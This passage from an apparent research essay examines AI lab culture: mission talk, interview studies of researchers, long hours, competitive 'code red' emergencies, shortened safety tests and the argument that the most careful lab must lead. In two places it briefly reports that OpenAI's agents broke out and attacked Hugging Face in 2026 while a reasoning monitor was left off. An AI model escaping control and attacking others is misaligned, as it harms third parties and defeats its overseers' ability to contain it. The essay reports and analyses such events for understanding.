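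Wilfley and colleagues measured how OpenAI's public vocabulary changed between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications, and counted how often 75 groups of related words appeared. On the website, "safe" and its variants appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024. "Risk" rose from 45 to 386 over the same two years. Phrases about benefiting humanity never appeared more than 18 times in a year, and only 16 of the articles used any form of the word "ethics". Wilfley and colleagues think the discussion has narrowed, with OpenAI talking about hazards it can manage and avoiding the language of justice and rights.

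OpenAI clearly came to talk about danger much more than about its benefits to humanity, at least in those words. The counts are a weaker measure of talk about civilisational stakes, because "safe" covers both protecting children online and preventing human extinction. They are also raw totals, which would rise if OpenAI published more. Technical uses of a word can also mislead. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017, probably because OpenAI was then writing about reinforcement learning, where a policy is a program's rule for choosing its next action.

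### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Little is publicly known about how Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI present the stakes to their staff. There are no detailed accounts of culture interviews or regular talks like Anthropic's. Reporters may have investigated these companies less thoroughly, or there may be less to report. DeepMind and Meta's AI division have rich parent companies, so their managers may have less need of a grand purpose to attract people.

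Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers from DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They do not list xAI among the employers. Every participant who worked at a frontier lab reported regular discussions there about AI that improves itself. One said that leaders raised these worries themselves and "encourage us to think about them". Field and colleagues did not reveal who worked where, to protect participants, so readers cannot tell which lab's leaders this participant was describing. Some participants contrasted Meta's culture of publishing its models with OpenAI's more closed approach.

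Most of the evidence therefore concerns Anthropic, which may be unusual among AI labs. Engineers at Meta, for example, may not hear anything like the Vision Quest described in the Post.

### Why the labs and universities disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues had invited 182 researchers to take part.

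That proportion is weak evidence about researchers in general. Field and colleagues found participants through papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, relevant workshops, and personal contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They deliberately included people with contrary views, but people who dismiss the idea are less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

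Most of the researchers at frontier labs saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. A lab researcher said that conversations about this are "encouraged by the top", even among colleagues who don't believe in AGI, whereas people in universities fear losing funding. Another participant said that an academic who raised these ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

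Participants offered several explanations for this, one being that people at the labs know more. A former lab researcher said that his colleagues had watched AI improve for years and had seen the arguments against further progress fail one after another. People at the labs also use new models weeks before the public does and see early training results for later ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasted a manager who uses AI to tidy up emails with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day and spends evenings discussing with friends whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

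Another explanation was that believers choose to work at the labs. Several participants had seen "deep believers" leave universities for the labs, and Anthropic's interviews presumably strengthen this tendency. More sceptical participants pointed to incentives, since labs need investors, who like big promises. Academics have incentives too, and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed.

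These explanations lead to different predictions. If knowledge explains the beliefs, lab researchers should keep them after leaving, and academics given the same access should start to share them. If the labs attract believers, new recruits should hold these views before they join. If money explains the beliefs, people should become more doubtful once they no longer own shares. Field and colleagues found that the four former lab researchers had mixed views about how clear the path was. But four people are too few to show which explanation is right, and some of them may have left because they already had doubts.

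Participants who knew China's AI researchers reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and a Chinese professor said that companies there just want to use AI to make money. Chinese models were only months behind American ones by 2026, so if working closely with advanced AI were enough to make people believe in an intelligence explosion, the belief ought to be more common in China than participants reported. However, Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative, and Chinese researchers may have reasons to keep quiet about such a belief.

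All three explanations are probably partly right. A believer joins a lab, sees impressive results there before anyone else, and acquires shares that will be worth more if the results continue. Even the believer may not know which of these most influences their views, and the interviews cannot separate them. Only one of the researchers developed the categories used in the analysis. For some of the figures, Field and colleagues had Claude sort the participants by their opinions, which is a little awkward because Anthropic makes Claude and the research includes opinions held at Anthropic.

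### What the belief does to people's lives

There appears to be no published survey of lab employees' wellbeing, life plans or beliefs about the stakes, and nobody has published a study of OpenAI or Anthropic like Kunda's study of Tech. The nearest equivalent is Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews with lab researchers.

Sun told Qureshi that she asks the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. This suggests that their pessimism about work is more than a sales pitch, since saying this privately to a friend would be an odd way to raise money. But because Sun's question is about somebody else's future, the answers don't show whether the researchers have changed their own plans.

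Sun also met a few influential people in AI who did not much mind whether humans stayed in control. One worried that the "monkeys", meaning people, might still be in charge after AGI. She does not think this view is common in the labs. She found that many in Silicon Valley use "doomer" as an insult for anyone who wants to slow down, and that the label deters young people from safety work. Researchers who hear at work that AI might kill everyone may therefore be embarrassed to sound worried about it in social settings.

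Vendrov slept badly at Anthropic and became very ill over Christmas. One night he lay awake at 2 a.m. worrying that the company was making a billion "traumatized bureaucrats", his description of the cautious, obedient character that it gave its AI. The strain of working on the end of the world may not explain his distress. He was already somewhat burned out from his own start-up when he joined, a long relationship had just ended, and he was unhappy with his projects. Anthropic also did not emphasise the worry that kept him awake.

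In September 2026 Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His colleague Samuel Marks added that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) responded to talk of everyone dying within the decade by jokingly proposing to buy better wine. Researchers could survey lab employees to see whether such beliefs affect their plans. People who give humanity a one in ten chance of dying out by 2036 might save less for retirement, or think harder about having children. If lab employees make the same plans as engineers with similar salaries elsewhere, that would be some evidence that they hold the belief less firmly than they say, although people don't always act on sincere beliefs, and many who believe in climate change still buy houses by the sea.

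### Comparing the labs with earlier firms

The table compares the two labs for which there is the most evidence with four of the earlier companies. It covers what leaders told staff or the public, which staff did not always believe.

| Company | Benefit promised | Harm admitted | Rival named | Deadline | Reward to staff | Can anyone check the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data General, late 1970s | A competitive computer | None | DEC, and a group inside the company | Yes, for finishing Eagle | The next project | Yes |
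| Apple's Macintosh team, early 1980s | A computer that changes the world | None | IBM, and the rest of Apple | The launch | Recognition as artists | Partly, through sales and use |
| Google, 2004 | Access to the world's information | Little, though "Don't be evil" implies a temptation | None central to the mission | None | Shares, perks and some free choice of projects | Mostly |
| Facebook, 2012 | A more open and connected world | Things broken by moving fast | None central to the mission | None | Shares | Connections yes, their value hardly |
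| OpenAI, 2026 | AGI that benefits humanity | Consequences for which no one is prepared | Other labs and, in lobbying, China | An automated researcher by March 2028 | High pay and a part in making AGI | Abilities yes, ultimate effects no |
| Anthropic, 2022–2026 | Cures for most diseases, and safer AI | A 20 to 30% chance of ruin, in the 2022 memo | OpenAI and China | None fixed | High pay, shares and a part in protecting humanity | Abilities yes, ultimate effects no |

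AI labs differ most from earlier technology firms in admitting that their product could kill people, a warning Steve Jobs did not give the Macintosh team. The admission might drive some employees away, but it can also make the work seem more important and the leaders more honest. It gives careful people a reason to join as well as ambitious ones. A lab that has warned of danger can also treat a misbehaving model as proof that it was right to worry, while a company that promises only benefits has trouble explaining bad news.

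Lab employees and zookeepers are also rewarded differently. Unlike zookeepers, very few lab employees have had to choose between the calling and the money, though Anthropic asks them to imagine that choice in its question about worthless stock.

OpenAI, like NASA in the 1960s, has a deadline by which anyone can see whether it has succeeded. Before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, Amodei instead promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. That promise is easier to defend on safety grounds, but it gives employees no date by which to judge him.

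### Whether the comparison is fair

An employee at one of the labs could object that the table compares warnings with advertisements. Jobs was exaggerating about a home computer, but if the danger from AI is real, lab leaders who tell their staff about it aren't practising normative control, or at least shouldn't be blamed for it.

Events in 2026 have made this objection more persuasive. In Field and colleagues' 2025 interviews, four participants said AI could do software tasks that took a person an hour or two, and expected it to progress to research projects of 40 hours or more. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing jobs of four to eight hours, though often with human help. These measures aren't identical, but they show progress in the direction the lab researchers predicted. The agents also attacked Hugging Face that summer, which would have seemed far-fetched to Kunda's engineers.

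Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that AI agents had wiped $2 trillion off the value of public software companies in ten weeks, a larger fall relative to the market than in the dot-com crash. Share prices can be wrong, and they can fall for several reasons. But investors had money at stake, and most had no mission to believe in. People at the labs who said years ago that AI would soon do much of a programmer's work were more accurate than those who laughed at them.

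Lab employees' having been right about AI's abilities is a reason to listen to them about danger, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of extinction is 1%, 10% or 30%. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, recommends asking of any such forecast who benefits from it, whether an unusual social circle has narrowed the forecaster's view, and what data it rests on. Lab employees do badly on the first two questions. On the third, they can point to real incidents and to models that keep improving, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a percentage. The false alarm over GPT-3 shows that people who are right about the direction of progress can still be years out on the timing.

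Kennedy had to persuade thousands of NASA employees that their part of the job mattered, even though NASA did go on to put people on the Moon. Comparing the labs with earlier organisations therefore doesn't imply that the labs' claims are as inflated as Apple's, so the objection isn't decisive.

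## Competitive alarms, long hours and shortened checks

Talk about a company's mission influences staff over years. When a competitor upsets their plans, technology executives sometimes declare an emergency to get a faster effect. They name a rival, tell staff to put off ordinary work and set a single goal until the danger passes.

Moving hundreds of engineers to a new task in a large company normally means winning a lot of arguments, because every project has somebody to defend it. Declaring an emergency lets an executive postpone a project without calling it a bad idea. When OpenAI announced a "code red" in 2025, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, described it as a way to "define priorities and define things that can be deprioritized" (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*). But anyone whose work isn't part of the single goal, including a safety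 tester, then has to explain why it can't wait.

### Microsoft and Netscape, 1995

On May 26, 1995, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's senior staff a memo, *The Internet Tidal Wave*, asking for every product plan to "go overboard on Internet features" (Gates, 1995). He called the internet the "most important single development" since the IBM personal computer and gave it "the highest level of importance" (Computer History Museum, *What Happened on May 26th*). He named Netscape, which made the most popular web browser, as the rival. Gates feared that if programs ran inside a browser, customers would stop caring whether their computers used Windows.

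The memo had no end date and required no weekend work, so it was closer to a change of strategy than to a modern code red. The plan most affected was for a private online service with its own publishing software, which Microsoft soon abandoned in favour of the open web.

Gates was right about the threat, which Microsoft had been slow to see. Petri's *20 Years Later* calls the response perhaps the company's finest hour, because Microsoft defeated Netscape and came to dominate the browser market. But the memo turned up a few years later in the US government's antitrust case, according to 1995 Blog (2020), and the courts found that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its Windows monopoly. Staff can't tell from a warning about a rival, even an accurate one, how far they may go to beat it.

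### Facebook and Google+, 2011

On the day Google launched its social network, Google+, in June 2011, Facebook's staff received an email at 1:45 p.m. telling them to gather around a neon sign that read "lockdown". Antonio García Martínez, who worked on Facebook's advertising products, described the scene in Vanity Fair five years later. Mark Zuckerberg told the crowd that whatever one company gained the other would lose. He finished with a line from a Roman senator, "Carthage must be destroyed", and posters with the Latin version soon appeared around the campus.

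Zuckerberg gave surprisingly cautious instructions, asking for a more reliable, faster and more pleasant site. Facebook normally told engineers that "done is better than perfect", but now the people working on its main pages were more careful about changing the code. Fortune China (2011) reported a different goal at the time, to copy some of the most praised features of Google+. Employees' main sacrifice was their weekends. The cafés stayed open on Saturdays and Sundays, and families could visit so that children could see their fathers.

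The advertising team came in too, although García Martínez says it could do little in a fight over users. He attributes its presence to solidarity and to a culture in which sacrificing your life for the company was partly a way of building the team.

Google claimed that Google+ had 40 million sign-ups in four months and later 100 million active users, which caused something close to panic at Facebook. García Martínez says that Google was counting anyone who had clicked a Google+ button anywhere in its services, and that few of these people posted much. By 2014 Google had more or less given up. He credits the lockdown with the victory. He had checked Google's car park one Sunday morning and found it empty, which he took as proof that only Facebook was fighting to the death. But he also says that people whose friends were all on Facebook were never going to leave. If so, Facebook might have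 won even if its staff hadn't worked Sundays.

### Google and ChatGPT, 2022

Eleven years later Google was the company under threat. About three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a code red. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had "upended" the work of numerous groups, and that managers moved teams onto new AI products until a conference expected in May. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* adds that some of the reassigned staff came from trust and safety, the department that deals with harmful uses of Google's products. The Decoder reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, every Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

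Pichai later laughed at the story. According to Search Engine Journal, he told an interviewer that he had not issued a code red, though other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. He confirmed that he was pressing teams to move urgently, so the dispute is mainly about whether to call that a code red.

Of the four emergencies, this one has the clearest documented link between a rival and weaker checks. A presentation reviewed by the New York Times described a "Green Lane" to speed AI products through fairness and ethics reviews, and said that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Fortune (2023) reported that Google, when asked about its plans for a chatbot, replied that it was still testing its technology internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

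Bard, the chatbot Google built in response, made a factual error in its public demonstration. It credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken years earlier, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. Rushing may have let that error through, but chatbots make such mistakes anyway. A more serious accusation comes from a single anonymous former employee, who alleges in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* that expert reviewers thought the chatbot was unsafe to release, and that a director edited their assessment before passing it to Google's leaders. The director had earlier told the New York Times that she corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document.

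Google was right to take ChatGPT seriously, since it became one of the most popular products in the world. But Google had more time to respond than its managers feared. It took about three years to catch up, and its search business survived in the meantime. By autumn 2025, its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users and its models were at least as good as OpenAI's.

### OpenAI and Gemini, 2025

In December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo declaring a code red and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that he postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. None of the postponed projects was a safety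 programme, and some were meant to make money.

The code red was to last eight weeks. OpenAI's alarms run from yellow through orange to red, and it had already declared code reds in response to DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. Altman expects one or two a year, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Winds Down Latest 'Code Red' After Gemini 3*. At that rate code reds become routine, and experienced employees may discount them. One employee told Kahn and colleagues that the mood was focused but not panicked, and that people who worked on ChatGPT were glad to have fewer distractions. Altman has compared a new competitor to a pandemic and said that "you just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

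OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Simo said the company had been preparing the model for months and that the code red had helped but had not determined the release date. At about the same time, Altman said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

By August 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with annualised revenue above $65 billion against about $40 billion, according to Time figures that 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) repeats. 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, blames an early misjudgement by OpenAI's leaders, who bet on ordinary people subscribing to ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude Code showed that there was more money in selling tools to programmers and their employers. Altman accepted most of the responsibility for a poor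 twelve months.

There were already signs of this when Altman wrote the memo. One estimate put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%, though it came from an investor in Anthropic and OpenAI disputed it. The misjudgement predated the code red, and the agents that Altman postponed were for shoppers and patients, not programmers. Still, he had told the whole company to concentrate on the product and the rival that turned out to matter less. These alarms are effective because they focus a company on a single rival, but that also makes it easier to overlook another.

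### How long people work

In February 2025 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, wrote to some of its AI researchers that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity". He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and said that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", the New York Times reported. According to The Verge, he meant the note for a small group at DeepMind, and his only formal role was a seat on the board. He also complained that Google's AI products were "overrun with filters" and that the company "can't keep building nanny products". Brin was asking the same people for longer hours and fewer restrictions, and he gave the race as the reason to hurry.

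His memo is good evidence of what a powerful founder wanted, but it doesn't show how long anybody worked. Most other reports rely on people describing their own hours. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers at several labs worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Robert Booth's *‘It’s going much too fast’*, which the Guardian published that December, quoted Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind as saying that everyone was working all the time and saw no natural stopping point. She said that even colleagues who had become rich took no holidays and had no time for friends.

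People who work long hours tend to overestimate them. John Robinson and colleagues compared Americans' estimates with their time diaries in *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (2011) and found that those who claimed to work 75 hours or more a week overestimated by about 25 hours. A researcher who reports a 100-hour week is probably working very hard, but there is reason to doubt the figure, particularly in an industry where exhaustion brings some prestige.

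The most boastful claims about working hours come from start-ups. Several have advertised a "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, which Chinese technology firms made famous and China's highest court declared illegal in 2021. In 2025 Scott Wu, who runs the coding company Cognition, offered to pay employees of a firm he had just bought to leave if they did not want to work more than 80 hours a week. Such announcements are partly advertising, since they appeal to investors and deter applicants who want shorter hours. They also come from small companies, so they are weak evidence of a typical week at OpenAI or Google.

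Two pieces of evidence of long hours are harder to dismiss. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that his team built the coding agent Codex in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight on most nights and through most weekends, while he had a newborn baby. The payments company Ramp found that San Francisco companies' card spending on restaurant meals and takeaways rose on Saturdays in 2025, a rise it did not see in other cities. People are unlikely to have spent this money to impress journalists. However, Ramp's figures cover all kinds of firms, not only AI labs, and French-Owen was describing a sprint to build one product.

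Wired reported in June 2025 that many OpenAI staff were working 80 hours a week and that the company planned to shut down almost entirely for a week so they could recover. Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time, and one OpenAI leader warned colleagues that Meta knew about the break and would use it to press them for quick decisions.

The extra hours may not produce much. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel reanalysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War. He found that beyond about 50 hours a week, each additional hour added less, and workers who did 70 hours produced hardly more than those who did 56. Training an AI model is very different from making shells, and a researcher may have to be awake when an experiment fails. But Brin offered no evidence for his sweet spot, and tired researchers' mistakes may take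 longer to notice than defective shells.

### Experiments on hurry, rivalry and goals

Critics of the labs often argue that rushing and rivalry make people behave worse. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim, though never on people deciding whether to release an AI model.

John Darley and Daniel Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973) is a famous study of hurry. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a wounded stranger. An experimenter told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

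Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who thought they were late. Having the parable in mind made no statistically significant difference. These percentages are imprecise because Darley and Batson analysed only 40 students. The 63% was five people out of eight, and the 10% was one out of ten.

Some of the hurried students seemed not to register that the man might need their help. Others arrived upset, and Darley and Batson suspected that these students had noticed him but felt torn because the experimenter was also depending on them. *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978), by Batson and other colleagues, followed this up. Hurry made students much less likely to help if they believed that the experimenter badly needed their results, but made little difference if they thought the results were unimportant.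 The 1978 study is closer to life in an AI lab, where employees believe they are rushing for something that matters.

Haste may cause people to miss things, but the evidence that it makes them dishonest is weaker. Shaul Shalvi and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who had only seconds to report a private die roll for money lied more than people who had longer. In *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020), Ine Van der Cruyssen and colleagues repeated one of the experiments twice, with larger samples and plans published in advance, and found no such effect.

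*Whatever It Takes to Win* (2016), by Gavin Kilduff, Adam Galinsky and colleagues, distinguishes rivalry from ordinary competition. A rival is a particular opponent with whom one has a history, so losing to them hurts more than missing the prize alone would. In experiments, people who faced or thought about a rival were more willing to use deception and unethical negotiating tactics than people who faced another competitor, and they misreported their own performance more. In the top division of Italian football, referees showed more cards for bad behaviour in matches between rivals. The football data can't rule out other causes, such as referees expecting trouble, but the experiments also link rivalry to unethical behaviour.

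Christopher To, Kilduff and colleagues later found in *Going for It on Fourth Down* (2018) that American football teams also took more risks against rivals. The study measured risk-taking rather than cheating, so it doesn't replicate the earlier finding, but it may be more relevant to an AI lab. OpenAI and Anthropic would count as rivals in Kilduff's sense because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A loss to Anthropic could affect OpenAI's executives more than an equal loss to an unfamiliar company.

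In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma had about 150 students make words from sets of letters over several rounds and mark their own work. They told some students to do their best and gave others a target of nine words a round, sometimes with a cash reward for reaching it. The researchers could secretly check the students' reports against their actual work. Students who had missed a target overstated their results more often than those told to do their best, even when no money was involved. They were especially likely to do so when they had fallen just short.

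Karen Niven and Colm Healy (2016) found that targets had a similar effect on working adults, but mainly on those already inclined to find moral excuses for their behaviour.

These experiments make it plausible that emergencies affect conduct, since an emergency combines a deadline, a named rival and a single target. They provide less evidence about judgement, because a student who adds an imaginary word knows that the claim is false. None of the experiments measured honest judgements under pressure, such as when a safety tester with four days left may conclude that an ambiguous result is good enough. A leader can also use an emergency to ask for more care, as in the Facebook lockdown.

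### Shorter safety tests

The best-documented case of an AI lab rushing a release is probably OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference and gave the safety staff nine days to test it. The staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. Those results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough. According to people familiar with the project, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI told the Washington Post that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

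In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its most powerful models, down from several months. The company had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers had less than a week for o3, a much more capable model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. METR, an independent group that tests models for dangerous abilities, noted that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

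OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The reply is partly reasonable, because a program can now run in an afternoon a set of questions that took people weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of care. But automation helps most with dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the tester who spoke about GPT-4 was describing dangers that took people two months to find.

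Within days of that report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit to the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help protects fewer people. But the provision also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else, as in the race models, and it leaves a company that is losing customers to decide whether the conditions apply. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

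Safeguards can be missing for reasons other than a shortage of time. When OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in summer 2026, the company already had a tool that could raise an alarm by monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on, according to 爱范儿's summary of Time's reporting. OpenAI said it had underestimated what the models could do. Hurry may have contributed to that misjudgement, but so could overconfidence. OpenAI also paused some training and held back its next model until new protections were ready, so commercial rivalry did not determine all of its decisions.

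A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) summarised the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, along with the company's description of the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. An OpenAI spokesperson then denied that the team had been disbanded, saying that it still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups are responsible for different dangers, but they disagree about whether there is still a team.

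Reviewers can also lose influence even when no one cancels a test. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Their colleagues were usually friendly. "No one was antagonistic to it," one interviewee said, but there was "this pressure to get this thing out". Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when any serious objection would delay the launch. Another said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team against a product launch. Managers judged staff by measures such as revenue or monthly users, so a person who raised a problem late risked their promotion.

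Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements, so those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or brave. Their accounts still describe launch dates crowding out reviews even in normal periods, when nobody had declared a code red.

Some interviewees got results by never mentioning ethics. One offered to help teams "make a better product", because everyone could support that. This approach works only when the harm would also make the product worse.

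### Whether talk or pressure does the work

Executives write alarming memos when a competitor is doing well, which is also when their company has most to lose by waiting. A company that shortens a test after such a memo might therefore have done so anyway. When Altman declared his code red, OpenAI hoped to raise another $100 billion and had lost dozens of its top researchers to competitors (Fortune, 2025). Its managers would have had good reasons to hurry even without a memo.

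Talk of competitive pressure also increases the pressure, which leads to more talk. Investors who hear of a code red may wonder whether to put some of their money into the rival, and some of OpenAI's investors did later back Anthropic as well. The rival's staff hear of it too, and learn that they are winning and should keep going. A month later, it is hard to tell how much of the pressure existed before the announcement.

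One cause sometimes operates without the other. García Martínez's advertising team worked weekends during a fight it could contribute almost nothing to, so commercial need can't explain its hours. In Darley and Batson's experiment, nothing bad would have happened to a student who arrived late, so the hurry came entirely from the experimenter's words. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, targets affected behaviour even with no money attached. The two experiments show that words alone can change behaviour, at least briefly and among students.

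GPT-4o is harder to classify. Google's conference was a real event with a fixed date, and a company that announces first may win valuable attention. But OpenAI chose to compete for that attention, and it seems unlikely that many customers would have left if the model had appeared two weeks later. Executives may have had a good estimate of what OpenAI would lose by waiting, or they may simply have hated the idea of Google getting all the attention that week.

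Researchers could separate these explanations if they had the companies' internal forecasts of what delays would cost. If managers shorten tests only when delay would be expensive, competitive pressure is probably the cause. If they also shorten tests when a week's delay would cost little, the talk, or the rivalry behind it, is part of the cause. No lab has published such forecasts. An employee who hears that a test must finish by Friday can still ask what the company would lose by finishing it on Monday, and whether anyone has estimated the loss.

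## The argument that the most careful company must stay ahead

When an employee asks why a safety test can't wait until Monday, a manager may answer that if the lab falls behind, a less careful company will lead and everyone will be in more danger. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, thinks this reasoning trapped Anthropic, according to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»* ("They really are afraid of what they are creating"). He found that people at Anthropic understood the dangers better than people at OpenAI did, but still concluded that if Anthropic did not build superhuman AI first, and as responsibly as it could, somebody else would build it. In his account, everyone could see that the race was dangerous but thought they couldn't be the first to stop.

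The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever this company does.
2. It matters a great deal who leads.
3. This company is more careful than whoever would lead in its place.
4. By taking part, this company does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.
5. When safety becomes costly, this company will spend its lead on it.

The conclusion depends on all five. A careful company can still do harm if it makes everyone else hurry, or if it wins a lead and never uses it.

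### Where the argument came from

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world. OpenAI began that December. In the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, Altman did not explain why he preferred that someone other than Google be first. He probably didn't need to, because Musk already feared what Demis Hassabis, who had sold his company DeepMind to Google, might do with AGI.

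Within about two years OpenAI's founders were using the argument against one another. In September 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to him on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. Sutskever agreed that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but said that for the same reason it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

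In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival qualified. OpenAI also said there that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI was still competing in autumn 2026, when some of its leaders were speaking of AGI's arrival and Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded lab, had overtaken it in revenue.

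Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders. In the Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*, Amodei asks why anyone would argue with someone they don't trust and whose vision they don't share. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* traces the company's founding thesis to the belief that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reached the frontier.

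Amodei added to Altman's version an idea he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Something like this may have happened with safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable document in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

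Musk reached the same conclusion, although he favoured a pause. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he incorporated the company that became xAI. When he presented it that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think this was realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. He hoped that an AI curious about the universe would find people too interesting to destroy. Altman, Amodei and Musk had each thought it too dangerous to leave AI to the existing developers, and they responded by founding three more companies.

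### Whether someone would build it anyway

The first premise has plenty of support. Several American companies have the money and people to build frontier models, and Chinese companies are only months behind. When one company refuses to do something, a competitor may also do it almost at once. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that when Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, within hours OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks.

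Someone would probably have built huge language models anyway, but perhaps years later. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* describes how slowly other companies followed OpenAI. Google's leaders did not commit the company to these models until ChatGPT frightened them. Chinese investors waited as well. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got a billion dollars without saying exactly what the technology would be good for. Amodei helped to lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he was among those who made huge language models arrive sooner.

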